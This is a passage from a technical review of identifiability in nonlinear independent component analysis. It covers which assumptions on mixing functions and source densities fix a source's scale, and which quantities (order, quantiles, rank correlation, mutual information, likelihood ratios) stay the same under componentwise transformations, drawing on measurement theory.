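The volume factor is the same in every condition. Dividing the equation for condition j by the one for condition 0 removes it, so the ratio p_j/p_0 has the same value at s and at h(s). If the densities belong to one exponential family with coefficients η_j, taking logarithms gives

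(η_j − η_0) · (T(s) − T(h(s))) = 0.

With K statistics in total, K+1 conditions give K such equations. If the differences η_j − η_0 are linearly independent, then T(h(s)) = T(s). If, in addition, no two source values have the same statistics, then h(s) = s.

For example, fixing the means of the Gaussian sources with changing means at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) rules out the 45-degree rotation, because it would move the second mean to (0.71, 0.71). For Gaussians that change only in variance, the last step of the proof fails because s and −s have the same square, so the axes can still be reversed even when the distributions are fixed.

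The published theorem's condition is slightly too weak. It requires the coefficients η_j to span the space, but the proof only works if their differences span it. Gaussians with variance 1 and means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) meet the published condition. But the three means lie on one line, and a reflection in that line preserves all three distributions while swapping the two sources and reversing both. The theorem holds if the means do not lie on a common line.

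If every ambiguity is removed, two laboratories with the same data and the same frozen distributions would assign the same coordinates to each observation. These coordinates are the sources in their own units only if the frozen distributions are the true ones. If the frozen distributions are instead those of φ(s), for some invertible φ, the model fits just as well and returns φ(s). If they are not the distributions of any function of the sources, no decoder can fit all the conditions.

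Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest that an analyst can also learn the distributions and freeze them partway through training, which avoids a poor fit caused by a bad guess. They recommend publishing the frozen values. The resulting scale is a convention, like Celsius for temperature, and other laboratories can adopt it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge that how to choose the distributions and how to interpret the result are still open questions.

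Learning a separate density for each source constrains the order of the sources less than fixing those densities in advance. In *PDGMM-VAE*, Wei and Sun (2026) give each hidden variable its own mixture-of-Gaussians prior and train these priors together with the encoder and decoder, without an auxiliary variable. They prove that if the priors all differ and are held fixed, any reordering of the hidden variables changes the training objective. But training can also swap the priors, and swapping two hidden variables together with their priors leaves the objective unchanged, so another training run may return a different order.

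A mixture prior does not narrow the scale much. Wei and Sun point out that a mixture with enough components can approximate almost any continuous density. It can therefore also approximate the density of φ(s) for almost any smooth φ. Wei and Sun also say that their analysis is not a full identifiability theorem for nonlinear mixtures.

### A log-normal source

Suppose a source s is the concentration of a chemical, and log s is Gaussian in every condition, with a mean and variance that differ between conditions. By the affine result, a model with Gaussian sources returns a·log s + b. A model with log-normal sources returns c·s^a, where c is positive and a is not zero. The table shows one possible output of the Gaussian model and two of the log-normal model.

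| Concentration s | Gaussian model: log s | Log-normal model: s | Log-normal model: s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 8 | 64 |

The steps between rows are equal in the first model and grow in the second. Even within the log-normal model, the data do not determine whether the concentration doubles or quadruples from one row to the next.

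The two models fit equally well. If the Gaussian model has coordinate y and decoder f̃, the matching log-normal model has coordinate e^y and a decoder that takes the logarithm of that coordinate before applying f̃. Both assign the same density to every observation in every condition, so their likelihoods agree on any data set, including held-out test data. A neural network may learn one decoder more easily than the other, but any difference in fit would reflect the network and its training.

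As with s³ + s, the choice of scale can reverse a comparison of averages. If log s is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 in one condition, and mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 in another, then the average of log s is higher in the second condition. But the average of s is higher in the first, at 2.72 compared with 2.12.

The usual score, MCC, would also be misleading here. If log s has variance 1, the Pearson correlation between s and log s is 0.76, so a Gaussian model that separated such sources perfectly would have an MCC of 0.76 against the true concentrations.

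### What the data can test

With data from a single condition, assuming that a separated source is Gaussian rules out almost no sources. The map Φ⁻¹(F(s)) from the construction of false solutions turns any source with a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function F into a standard Gaussian, so the assumption only selects the scale on which the source is expressed.

A second condition makes the assumption testable, because the same map must make the source Gaussian in both. The assumption fails for the first machine in the workshop. Its daytime draw is exponential with mean 1, so the map that makes it Gaussian is Φ⁻¹(1 − e^(−s)). Any other scale on which the daytime draw is Gaussian is an affine function of this one. The table shows the result of applying the map to the night-time draw, whose mean is 3.

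| Percentile at night | Draw | Value on the scale that is Gaussian by day | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.08 | −1.45 | 2.60 |
| 50 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 97.5 | 11.07 | 4.16 | 3.01 |

The two distances would be equal for a Gaussian, so no scale makes the draw Gaussian on both shifts, and an analyst with enough data can reject the Gaussian assumption. The asymmetry is modest, though, and clearest in the tails, where a small sample has few observations.

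A source that passes the test has some scale on which it is Gaussian in every condition. The concentration passes, and its Gaussian scale is log s. Passing does not show that this is the source's natural scale or the one anyone would want to read. The test gives the same result for a Gaussian model, a log-normal model, and a model that uses the cube or any other smooth invertible function of a Gaussian variable.

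Only knowledge about the source can justify preferring one of them. A quantity tends to be roughly Gaussian if many small independent effects add up to produce it, and roughly log-normal if they multiply. A concentration cannot be negative, so it cannot be exactly Gaussian on its own scale, however well a Gaussian model fits the data.

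## What restricting the mixing function does to the scale

If a model replaces the sources s with distorted sources φ(s), it must also replace the mixing function f with f ∘ φ⁻¹ to produce the same observations. Restricting the allowed mixing functions can therefore reduce the ambiguity in the scale. It can also make the sources separable without an auxiliary variable, by excluding false solutions that mix them. The table groups the main results by what they leave undetermined.

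| Mixing function | Sources | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Jacobian | Independent | Order, and an invertible function of each source |
| Piecewise affine | Mixture of Gaussians | An affine map, which may blend the sources |
| Piecewise affine | The same, with a condition on the variances | Order, and an affine function of each source |
| Conformal | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Order, directions, zero points and one common unit |
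| Analytic | Independent, with a known density that has kinks | Order and directions |
| Any smooth invertible function | Density with jumps at fixed values of each source | Order and directions, and all detail between the jumps |

### Sparse mixing

Structural sparsity requires that, for every source, some group of observed variables has that source and no other in common. Three positive sources can meet this condition as follows:

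x_1 = s_1 + s_2²,  x_2 = s_2 + s_3²,  x_3 = s_3 + s_1².

Only s_1 affects both x_1 and x_3, only s_2 affects both x_1 and x_2, and only s_3 affects both x_2 and x_3. The workshop fails the condition because both instruments respond to both machines. To meet it with two machines and two instruments, each machine would need an instrument that responds only to it, so there would be no mixing to undo.

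*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* shows that structural sparsity can identify the sources up to a permutation and a componentwise invertible transformation. The learned Jacobian must have no more non-zero entries than the true one, which has six in the example. There, s_1 affects two observed variables, but a coordinate that moved s_1 and s_2 together would generally affect all three. Mixing the sources therefore tends to add non-zero entries. A componentwise distortion only multiplies each column of the Jacobian by a non-zero factor, which leaves every zero in place, so sparsity cannot narrow down the scale of each source.

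Counting nonzero entries does not exclude Darmois's false solution, whose coordinates are independent. It makes x_1 depend on one coordinate, x_2 on two and x_3 on three, which again gives six entries. The theorem excludes it by a further assumption about the learned Jacobian, J_f·T, where T varies from point to point. This product must keep its zeros when a constant matrix with the same pattern of zeros replaces T, which rules out zeros that come from cancellation. The paper describes this assumption as almost always satisfied, but Darmois's solution violates it in this example.

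A corollary narrows the scale. If the sources are already separated, the mixing function preserves volume and the sources are independent Gaussians, then only a componentwise linear transformation remains (strictly an affine one, since a shift also preserves volume). The proof uses the Gaussian densities, but volume preservation is enough by itself. If both models preserve volume, then

φ_1′(s_1) · ... · φ_n′(s_n) = ±1

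at every point. When s_1 varies alone, the other factors stay fixed, so φ_1′ must be constant, and the same holds for every other source.

The assumption of volume preservation determines this scale. Take a radius r and an angle θ as sources, mixed by x = (r cos θ, r sin θ). The determinant of the Jacobian is r, so the mixing does not preserve area. If r²/2 replaces r as the source, the determinant becomes 1. An analyst who assumed volume preservation would therefore recover an affine function of r²/2, whether or not that was the quantity of interest. For some mixing functions, no componentwise change of the sources makes the determinant constant. In the three-source example, the determinant is 1 + 8·s_1·s_2·s_3, which is not a product of one-source functions.

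In the paper's simulations, a sparsity penalty gave the highest average MCC when the data met the paper's conditions, and the score stayed stable as the number of sources grew. These runs are weak evidence for the theorem, because the data also met other constraints and the network preserved volume by design. The penalty also acted on the Jacobian of the unmixing function, which can be dense even when the Jacobian of the mixing function is sparse. In the three-source example, all nine entries of the unmixing Jacobian are non-zero.

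Sparsity can fail in ordinary situations. In the paper's example, several microphones stand close together in a safari park, and each one records almost every animal. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the approach to more observed variables than sources. For dense mixing, Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, propose the condition that the sources influence the observed variables in sufficiently different ways. This condition requires at least twice as many observed variables as sources, but neither zeros in the Jacobian nor independent sources.

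### Piecewise affine mixing

A piecewise affine function divides the space of sources into regions and is affine on each. Neural networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, compute functions of this kind. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) combines such a mixing function with sources that follow a mixture of Gaussians. The number of Gaussians can be unknown, and the sources can be dependent.

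If two models produce the same observations, their mixing functions are both affine near a typical observation, so an affine map relates their sources there. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values on one small region determine it everywhere, and the same affine map must carry the whole of one source distribution to the other. This argument only works if there is a region where each observation comes from only one source value. Kivva and colleagues give a counterexample without such a region, using f(s) = |s|. Equally weighted mixtures of narrow Gaussians centred at −2, −1 and 3, and at −2, 1 and 3, give the same observations, but no affine map relates the two mixtures.

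An affine map can still blend the sources, and this result is the best possible without further assumptions, because any invertible affine map turns a Gaussian mixture into another one and leaves the mixing function piecewise affine. To separate the sources, Kivva and colleagues assume that they are independent within each component and that some pair of components has a different variance ratio for every source. The component then acts as an unobserved auxiliary variable. Two components can be enough for any number of sources, whereas the assumption of variability needs 2n+1 values of u. Kivva and colleagues' assumptions identify the sources up to their order and an affine function of each.

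The two assumptions exclude different distortions. Doubling positive values and leaving negative ones unchanged keeps the mixing piecewise affine, but it puts a jump in the density at zero, which no Gaussian mixture has. The distortion s³ + s breaks both assumptions. The scale is again assumed, this time through the form of f and the form of the densities together. It is also hard to enforce in practice because, over a bounded range, a network with enough pieces can approximate s³ + s as closely as desired, and a mixture with enough components can approximate the resulting density.

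In 50 small simulations, Kivva and colleagues computed the likelihood directly and found that it was highest at the true parameters every time. They also trained an autoencoder with ReLU units ten times on images of handwritten digits. The mean correlation between the hidden variables from different runs was 0.70 before an affine alignment and 0.91 after it. An affine ambiguity would produce this pattern, but comparing runs with each other doesn't show whether they recovered the true sources.

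### Conformal mixing

A conformal map preserves angles. Near each point it acts like a rotation or reflection combined with a change of size, so its Jacobian is a number λ(s) times an orthogonal matrix. This fixes the scale of separated sources almost completely. If f and f ∘ φ⁻¹ are both conformal, so is φ, and therefore

|φ_1′(s_1)| = |φ_2′(s_2)| = ... = |φ_n′(s_n)|

at every point. The first term depends only on s_1 and the second only on s_2, so they can be equal everywhere only if both are constant. Every source is then stretched by the same factor.

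Buchholz and colleagues prove that the sources can also be separated when the mixing function is conformal, up to a signed permutation, a shift and one common scale factor. For more than two sources, they use Liouville's theorem, which limits the conformal maps from a space to itself to shifts, rotations, reflections and rescalings, possibly combined with the inversion that sends x to x/|x|². As in linear ICA, at most one source may be Gaussian. With two sources, there are far more conformal maps, and the theorem for that case assumes that each source ranges over a bounded interval and has a density that stays between two positive limits.

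This result determines the size of one source relative to another only because it assumes that the mixing is conformal in the sources as listed. Suppose x is a rotation of (s_1, 2·s_2, s_3). The mixing is then conformal in s_1, 2·s_2 and s_3 but not in s_1, s_2 and s_3, so an analyst who assumed conformal mixing would recover 2·s_2 instead of s_2. Buchholz and colleagues generalize this in a corollary. If the model lets each source pass through its own smooth increasing function before the conformal map, the whole componentwise ambiguity returns, even though the data are the same.

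In 2021, Gresele and colleagues proposed a weaker restriction, which requires only that the columns of the Jacobian be perpendicular. The columns can have any lengths, so every componentwise distortion remains possible. According to Forré, this condition excludes Darmois's solutions but is not known to identify the sources fully. Buchholz and colleagues prove a local result, that no gradual deformation confined to the interior of the source range can keep the columns perpendicular and leave the data distribution unchanged. Volume preservation does not provide even this local guarantee. It allows false solutions that mix the sources, even when the source distribution is known, so the corollary on volume-preserving mixing has to assume separation first.

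### Analytic mixing and densities with kinks

In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) reverse the assumptions of the piecewise affine result, so that the mixing function and its inverse are analytic and the source density has the kinks. The sources are independent and share one known density, whose logarithm changes slope abruptly at one or more points. The main example is the Laplace density, whose logarithm, log ρ(s) = −|s| − ln 2, has a kink at zero.

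Let h take the true sources to the learned ones. Both follow the same density, so the change-of-variables formula gives, for Laplace sources,

|h_1(s)| + ... + |h_n(s)| − |s_1| − ... − |s_n| = log |det J_h(s)|.

The right-hand side is analytic, because h is analytic and its determinant is never zero. All the kinks on the left must therefore cancel.

The term |s_1| has a kink everywhere on the plane s_1 = 0, and only a learned coordinate that is zero there can cancel it. Some h_l must then be zero on a whole patch of the plane, and an analytic function that is zero on a patch of a plane is zero on all of it. Two learned coordinates cannot both vanish on the plane, because their gradients would be parallel and J_h would be singular. Each plane therefore belongs to one learned coordinate, which has the form

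h_l(s) = r(s)·s_1,

where r is analytic and never zero.

r might still depend on all the sources, so they are not yet separated. Near the plane s_1 = 0, and away from the other planes, the only terms that can have a kink sum to (|r| − 1)·|s_1|. An analytic function times |s_1| is analytic only if the function is zero, so r is 1 or −1 everywhere. For other densities, Manring and Huang reach the same conclusion by comparing Taylor coefficients on the two sides of the kinks. If there are several kinks, h must preserve or reverse their order.

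The theorem leaves the order, sign and translation of the sources undetermined. But a known density allows at most one reversal of each source, so a shift can only occur as part of that reversal, as in 10 − s for a density symmetric about 5. If the density is not symmetric, the reversal is not analytic, and only the order remains undetermined.

The kinks separate the sources, but the scale comes from the known source density. Manring and Huang write that scaling and translation are "embedded in the knowledge of the source distribution". Suppose the true source is w³ + w, where w has a Laplace density. The function w³ + w has an analytic inverse, so a model with w as its source also has analytic mixing, and an analyst who assumed a Laplace density would recover w rather than w³ + w.

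Both assumptions matter. Converting the sources to Gaussians, rotating them and converting them back gives false solutions. For Laplace sources these are not analytic, because the kink in the Laplace density produces a kink in the conversion. A gamma density is analytic wherever it is positive, so the conversion is analytic too, and requiring analyticity does not rule out the false solutions.

In simulations, Manring and Huang trained normalising flows (invertible neural networks fitted by maximum likelihood) using tanh, an analytic function, as the activation. Each model used the true source density. Mixture A applied a nonlinear function to each output of a linear mixture, and mixture B was a three-layer network. The table gives the average MCC over five data sets, each with 25 sources and 5,000 observations.

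| Source density | Kink | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | yes | 0.953 | 0.916 |
| Mixture of two Laplace densities | yes | 0.939 | 0.904 |
| Gaussian | no | 0.417 | 0.423 |
| Gamma | no | 0.432 | 0.399 |
| Triangular | yes | 0.385 | 0.395 |
| Laplace cut off at −2 and 2 | yes | 0.400 | 0.394 |

Recovery failed in the last two rows even though they meet the theorem's conditions, as Manring and Huang had expected. On a closed and bounded set, analytic functions can approximate any smooth function as closely as desired, including the false solutions that the theorem excludes. A network can therefore fit the data almost perfectly without separating the sources. They point out that the result of Kivva and colleagues has the same limitation.

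They exempt the Laplace density because its range is unbounded. This cannot be the whole explanation, because any finite sample has a bounded range, and 5,000 Laplace draws rarely fall much outside −10 to 10. The models for the two bounded densities also had an extra tanh layer at the output, which may have made training harder.

Another comparison, with five Laplace sources and 10,000 observations, varied the activation function. Networks with tanh scored 0.94 on both mixtures. Networks with LeakyReLU, which is piecewise linear and not covered by the theorem, scored 0.14 and 0.07. Any rotation of five sources with equal variances would score at least 0.2, so the LeakyReLU networks probably failed to train. Their scores are therefore poor evidence that analytic activations matter for identifiability.

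Manring and Huang also fitted models to the daily returns of 15 large companies from January 1999 to August 2026. With no true sources to compare against, they trained ten models from different starting points and correlated their coordinates. The average MCC between models was 0.87 with a Laplace density and 0.52 with a Gaussian one. A piecewise affine network with Gaussian mixtures reached 0.48, which they take as a sign that the stock data violate the assumptions of Kivva and colleagues, though poor training could also produce a low MCC. The Laplace result shows that the coordinates are reproducible, but not that they are in natural units, because all ten models assumed the same density and so the same scale.

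### Jumps in the density

A jump in the density is a sharper feature than a kink, and assuming one makes it possible to drop both the independence of the sources and almost every restriction on f. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the joint density of the sources jumps at certain values of each source, whatever the values of the others. With two sources, the jumps form a grid of horizontal and vertical lines. The mixing function f can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse.

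The density of x is the density of the sources divided by |det J_f|, which is continuous and never zero, so mixing can bend the grid but cannot create or remove a jump. The aim is to find an unmixing function that lines the jumps up with the axes again. Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove that any such function matches each line of the new grid to one line of the old, keeps parallel lines together and preserves or reverses their order. The proof requires a connected support and a "backbone", a set of grid lines, one for each source, that meet at a point, each crossing every line that belongs to the other sources.

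Suppose a source ranges from 0 to 4 and its density jumps at 0.5 and 2. The recovered coordinate might have its jumps at 10 and 11. An analyst can tell that 1.9 and 2.1 lie in different cells but cannot distinguish 0.6 from 1.9, which lie in the same cell. Within a cell, the sources need not be separated. One could rotate the points in a small disc inside the cell, with the rotation shrinking to zero at the disc's edge, and every jump would stay in place. The result is therefore weaker than recovery up to a componentwise transformation. The cell boundaries come from the data rather than from an assumed unit, and they give the order of the cells, up to axis reversal, but not the distances between them.

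Such jumps may occur in nature. Barin-Pacela and colleagues observe that people are usually standing or lying down, rarely at 45 degrees, and they found a grid of sharp density changes in NASA's data on the brightness of stars and the radii of planets. A finite sample can show steep changes but not true jumps. In their experiment, which used linear mixing, their method recovered the grid from correlated sources, while linear ICA left it rotated and sheared.

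In *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025), Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear mixing and called the extension Cliff. Cliff estimates a smooth density for each coordinate and each pair of coordinates. Training rewards steep changes in density concentrated at a few values of a coordinate, and penalises changes whose position depends on another coordinate. A further term stops each coordinate from collapsing to a single value.

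On synthetic data with two sources, Cliff reached an MCC of 94.1 out of 100, against 91.6 for IOSS, a method that looks for sources whose ranges do not depend on each other. On images of two balls, with their four position coordinates as sources, the scores with rank correlation were 71.1 for Cliff and 60.5 for IOSS. On Shapes3D, a standard set of rendered images, Cliff scored 80.3 for disentanglement and the best competitor scored 70.6. However, the researchers chose the training settings by that same score, which requires knowing the true sources. The MCC also depends on accuracy inside the cells, which the theorem does not guarantee, so these results do not directly measure how often Cliff puts an observation in the right cell.

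## What every componentwise change leaves unchanged

If nothing restricts the source densities or the mixing function, two laboratories with the same data can report the coordinates y and y³ + y for the same source, and neither is wrong. They can still agree on any quantity that is the same in both coordinates. A quantity that stays the same under every allowed change is called an invariant, and it is a property of the source, not just of one description of it.

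### The test in measurement theory

The test is older than ICA. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to their numbers leave them just as usable, such as converting inches to centimetres. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) built on this idea in *Basic Measurement Theory*. They call a change from one acceptable assignment of numbers to another an admissible transformation, and they call a numerical statement meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true.

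Ratios of temperatures fail the test because they depend on the scale. The ratio of 0 °C to 5 °C is 0, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 32 and 41, and their ratio is 0.78. Ratios of temperature differences pass because the shift between the two scales cancels in each difference. Muntz (2026), in *Dimensional Analysis is a Gauge Theory*, uses this example to point out that a ratio can have no unit and still depend on the choice of units.

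| Scale | Admissible transformations | Invariant | Where it occurs in ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | whether two values are equal | discrete sources |
| Ordinal | increasing or decreasing maps | order, up to reversal | nonlinear ICA with unrestricted densities |
| Interval | a·s + b | ratios of differences | linear ICA; nonlinear ICA with Gaussian sources |
| Ratio | a·s with a > 0 | ratios | nonlinear ICA with gamma sources |

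Stevens allowed only increasing maps for ordinal scales. Suppes and Zinnes also allow decreasing ones, and attribute the usual restriction to "hallowed customs and practices". Their version fits nonlinear ICA, where a continuous invertible change of a source that ranges over an interval must be either increasing or decreasing. Narens (1981) also requires the new numbers to cover the same range as the old, and this requirement makes the componentwise changes a group. Interval scales in ICA have no fixed direction either, because linear ICA leaves the sign undetermined, according to Forré.

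Nonlinear ICA can recover a source up to a smooth invertible map of the line, and every such map is either increasing or decreasing. Muntz assigns these maps to nominal scales, whose values are arbitrary labels, such as football players' numbers. But on a nominal scale, two players could swap numbers while the others keep theirs, and no increasing or decreasing map can make that change.

In measurement theory, the admissible transformations usually come from comparisons that an experimenter can make, such as which of two minerals scratches the other. In ICA, they come from an identifiability theorem. This difference does not affect the test, because Suppes and Zinnes define a scale's type by the set of acceptable assignments alone. Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply the same criterion to generative models, where it guarantees that two research groups with different but equivalent fits reach the same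 conclusion.

A statement can fail the test and still be true. When the two machines in the workshop draw 2 and 1, the first draws twice as much as the second. The analyst cannot learn this from the readings, but someone with a power meter can. Muntz discusses a stronger principle, that only invariant quantities are physically real, and finds it too restrictive because it would exclude mass and force while keeping their ratios. The milder view is that a quantity may change with its description and still take part in relations that hold in every description. For a source, x = f(s) is such a relation, provided that f changes along with s.

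### Equality, order and quantiles

Let y = φ(s) be the recovered coordinate of a source s, where φ is continuous and either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. Reordering the sources only changes their labels, so it does not affect what follows once the analyst has matched the coordinates.

Two observations share a value of s exactly when they share a value of y, because y = φ(s) and φ is invertible. The observations with a given value of a source form a surface in the data space, or a curve if there are two sources. In the s³ + s example, s_2 = x_2 − x_1, so the curves for s_2 are parallel lines. The distortion changes the values assigned to these lines but not which observations lie on each line.

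An increasing φ keeps the order of any two values, and a decreasing φ reverses it. Ten different values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the data narrow these to two, one the reverse of the other. Some facts are the same in both orders, such as whether one observation lies between two others or at one end of the range.

Quantiles follow from order. Let F be the distribution function of s, so that F(s) is the proportion of values no greater than s, and assume that F is continuous. If φ is increasing,

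P(φ(S) ≤ φ(s)) = P(S ≤ s) = F(s).

If φ is decreasing, the first probability equals P(S ≥ s) = 1 − F(s). An observation at the 84th percentile of the source is therefore at either the 84th or the 16th percentile of the coordinate, and the median observation stays at the median. As Stevens noted, an observation at the mean generally stays at the mean only if the change is affine.

This applies to the position of an observation, not to a value interpolated between two observations. The median of 1, 2, 4 and 8 is usually taken to be 3, halfway between the middle two values. On a log₂ scale, the same convention gives 1.5, which corresponds to about 2.83 on the original scale. Stevens considered such interpolation strictly illegitimate on an ordinal scale.

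### Dependence between sources

Sources that are independent given u can be dependent when u is ignored, and a source can depend on a variable outside the model. The copula, which is the joint distribution of the quantiles U_i = F_i(s_i), describes this dependence without reference to any scale. A componentwise change either keeps each quantile U_i or turns it into 1 − U_i, so the copula stays the same up to reflections.

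Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of two quantiles. Quantiles of a continuous variable have mean ½ and variance 1/12, so for the quantiles U and V of two sources it equals

12·E[UV] − 3.

Replacing V by 1 − V changes 12·E[UV] − 3 to 3 − 12·E[UV], which reverses the sign but leaves the absolute value unchanged.

Stevens disagreed, and listed rank correlation under interval scales because it treats the steps between successive ranks as equal. But his own criterion is invariance under the scale's transformations, and an increasing map changes no rank, so rank correlation belongs with ordinal scales. Treating the steps as equal is also harmless, because the difference between two ranks counts positions in the ordering and requires no assumption about how far apart the underlying values are.

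Independence survives any invertible change. For any sets A and B,

P(φ(S) in A and T in B) = P(S in φ⁻¹(A) and T in B),

and if S and T are independent, the right-hand side is the product of the two separate probabilities. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use this to justify a method of finding causes. If x_1 causes x_2 and not the other way round, x_1 is independent of one of the recovered coordinates, whatever scale that coordinate is on.

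Conditional independence given s is also unchanged if φ is invertible, because knowing φ(s) is then the same as knowing s. Suppose two instruments each measure s with their own independent error. Their readings are independent given s but not given |s|, because both readings then tend to have the same unknown sign. Conditioning on a folded coordinate, such as the kind time-contrastive learning returns, can therefore make two variables look dependent when the source fully explains their relation.

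Mutual information measures how strong a dependence is. It is the average of

ln [p(s, t) / (p(s)·p(t))],

and is zero only for independent variables. Under a smooth change y = φ(s), the joint density p(s, t) and the single density p(s) are both divided by |φ′(s)|, so the ratio stays the same at every point. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives this argument for smooth invertible maps, including maps of several variables at once. *Beyond Normal* (2023) needs no derivatives. Its proof divides the values of each variable into finitely many cells, computes the information between the cells, and shows that any division on one scale has a counterpart on the other with the same result. Mutual information is the upper limit over all such divisions, so it agrees as well.

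The table shows two sources that are jointly Gaussian when u is ignored, each with variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.6.

| Coordinates | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 and s_2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| e^(s_1) and e^(s_2) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| e^(−s_1) and e^(s_2) | −0.26 | −0.58 | 0.22 |

A componentwise change can alter the absolute value of a Pearson correlation, and it can change the sign even without reversing an axis. Suppose s is 1, 2 and 4 in three observations, and another variable is 0, 6 and 1. Their Pearson correlation is −0.03, but replacing s with log₂ s makes it 0.16. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

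### Comparing two conditions

The likelihood ratio p_1(s)/p_0(s) measures how much more typical a source value s is of condition 1 than of condition 0. The factor |φ′(s)| cancels, as in the proof for frozen source distributions, so the ratio is the same for s and φ(s).

Suppose a source is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 0 in one condition and mean 1 in the other. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is s − ½. On the exponential scale y = e^s, it is ln y − ½, which has the same value for the same observation. Its average in the second condition, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is therefore 0.5 nats on both scales. The difference between the two means changes from 1 to 2.83. The difference in units of the pooled standard deviation also changes, from 1 to 0.64.

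Reversing an axis also leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so the ratio can be used to label the ends of the axis the same way whichever direction it runs. The first machine in the workshop draws 1 on average by day and 3 at night, and its night-to-day likelihood ratio rises with the draw. The end of the recovered coordinate where this ratio is higher is therefore more typical of the night, whether the values there are high or low.

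For the same machine, a random night-time draw exceeds a random daytime draw with probability 0.75. Any increasing change keeps this probability the same, and a decreasing one changes it to 0.25.

A distortion can reverse the order of two conditions' averages, but for some pairs of conditions no increasing distortion does so. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains when the order is preserved. On a scale that is almost flat except for a steep rise at one value z, comparing averages amounts to comparing how often each condition exceeds z. So if the order of the averages is the same on all increasing scales, the condition with the higher average must exceed z at least as often as the other, for every z. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance.

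Dominance is also sufficient. If F_0 and F_1 are the two distribution functions and both averages exist, then

average of φ in condition 1 − average of φ in condition 0 = ∫ (F_0(s) − F_1(s))·φ′(s) ds.

This is positive for every increasing φ if F_1 is never above F_0 and is below it over some range. In the workshop, 1 − e^(−s/3) is below 1 − e^(−s) for every positive s, so the first machine's average is higher at night on every increasing scale on which the averages exist. Both averages change with the scale, but the statement "the night-time average is higher" is invariant up to reversal. Following Adams and others, Hand stresses that meaningfulness is a property of statements, not of statistics. A blanket ban on averages for ordinal data would therefore be too strict.

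### The mixing function

Replacing s_i by φ_i(s_i) divides column i of the mixing function's Jacobian by φ_i′(s_i). Because this factor is non-zero, the pattern of zeros stays the same, as with sparse mixing. Once the sources are separated, the data therefore determine which measurements respond to which source at a given observation.

A componentwise change divides every entry in a column by the same factor, so it preserves the ratio of any two entries as well as the zeros, provided the ratio's denominator is not zero. In the workshop, the entries for the second machine are 1 and −1, so on any scale for that machine, a change in its draw moves the two instruments by equal amounts in opposite directions. Ratios between entries in different columns can change, because each source has its own factor.

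A componentwise change also preserves whether two sources interact. It divides the mixed derivative ∂²x_k/∂s_1∂s_2 by φ_1′·φ_2′, so if the derivative is zero on one scale, it is zero on all of them. On a box-shaped range, it is zero everywhere exactly when x_k is a function of s_1 plus a function of s_2, with any other sources held fixed. For example, the first instrument in the workshop reads s_1 + s_2. If the coordinates are y_i = log_2 s_i, the reading is 2^(y_1) + 2^(y_2), which is still a sum of separate contributions but no longer the sum of the coordinates.

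### What the test rules out

The function log₂ maps the values 1, 2 and 4 to 0, 1 and 2, so gaps of 1 and 2 become equal. The function −1/s, which is also increasing for positive s, maps the same values to −1, −0.5 and −0.25, so the first gap becomes the larger. Which of two gaps is wider therefore cannot even be determined from the data. Suppes and Zinnes call a scale hyperordinal if it preserves the order of differences, and nonlinear ICA with unrestricted densities does not provide such a scale.

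Log₂ maps 1 to 0 and 2 to 1, so it preserves neither the zero point nor the fact that the second value is twice the first. The table shows other quantities that are not invariant.

| Quantity | Original scale | New scale | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1, 2 and 4 | 2.33 | log₂ s | 1, which corresponds to 2 |
| Variances of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 1 and 1 | e^s | 4.67 and 34.5 |
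| Differential entropies of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), in nats | 1.42 and 1.42 | e^s | 1.42 and 2.42 |
| Peaks in the density of N(0, 1) | one | tanh s | two |

A componentwise change can alter differential entropy, which is the average of −ln p(s). Replacing s with φ(s) adds the average of ln |φ′(s)|, so doubling every value increases the entropy by ln 2. In the table, two conditions have equal entropies before the change and different ones after it, although the divergence between them stays at 0.5 nats. Mutual information stays the same because it equals the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy, and the added terms cancel.

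Applying tanh to a Gaussian source s gives a density with two peaks without creating two groups, though people often read two peaks in a histogram as a sign of two groups. The density of tanh s is 0.40 in the middle and 0.77 near each end, at −0.96 and 0.96, because tanh squeezes the tails of the Gaussian into a small space. A true gap, where no values occur, is preserved by every continuous invertible change, which can widen or narrow the gap but cannot fill it.

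A componentwise change need not preserve linearity either. If an instrument's reading is proportional to s_2, plotting it against log₂ s_2 gives a curve, so a straight line on a plot of a measurement against a recovered coordinate is no evidence of a linear law.

A componentwise change can alter the formula for combining two values without altering the physical fact it describes. Suppose one job makes a machine draw 1 unit, another makes it draw 2, and running both makes it draw 3. On the log₂ scale these values are 0, 1 and 1.58, so adding the first two no longer gives the third. The jobs still combine to give the same physical level, but the formula is now log₂(2^a + 2^b), where a and b are the log values for the two jobs. Hand gives a geometric example in which two rods are combined by laying them at right angles and taking the hypotenuse, so the squares of their lengths add, not the lengths.

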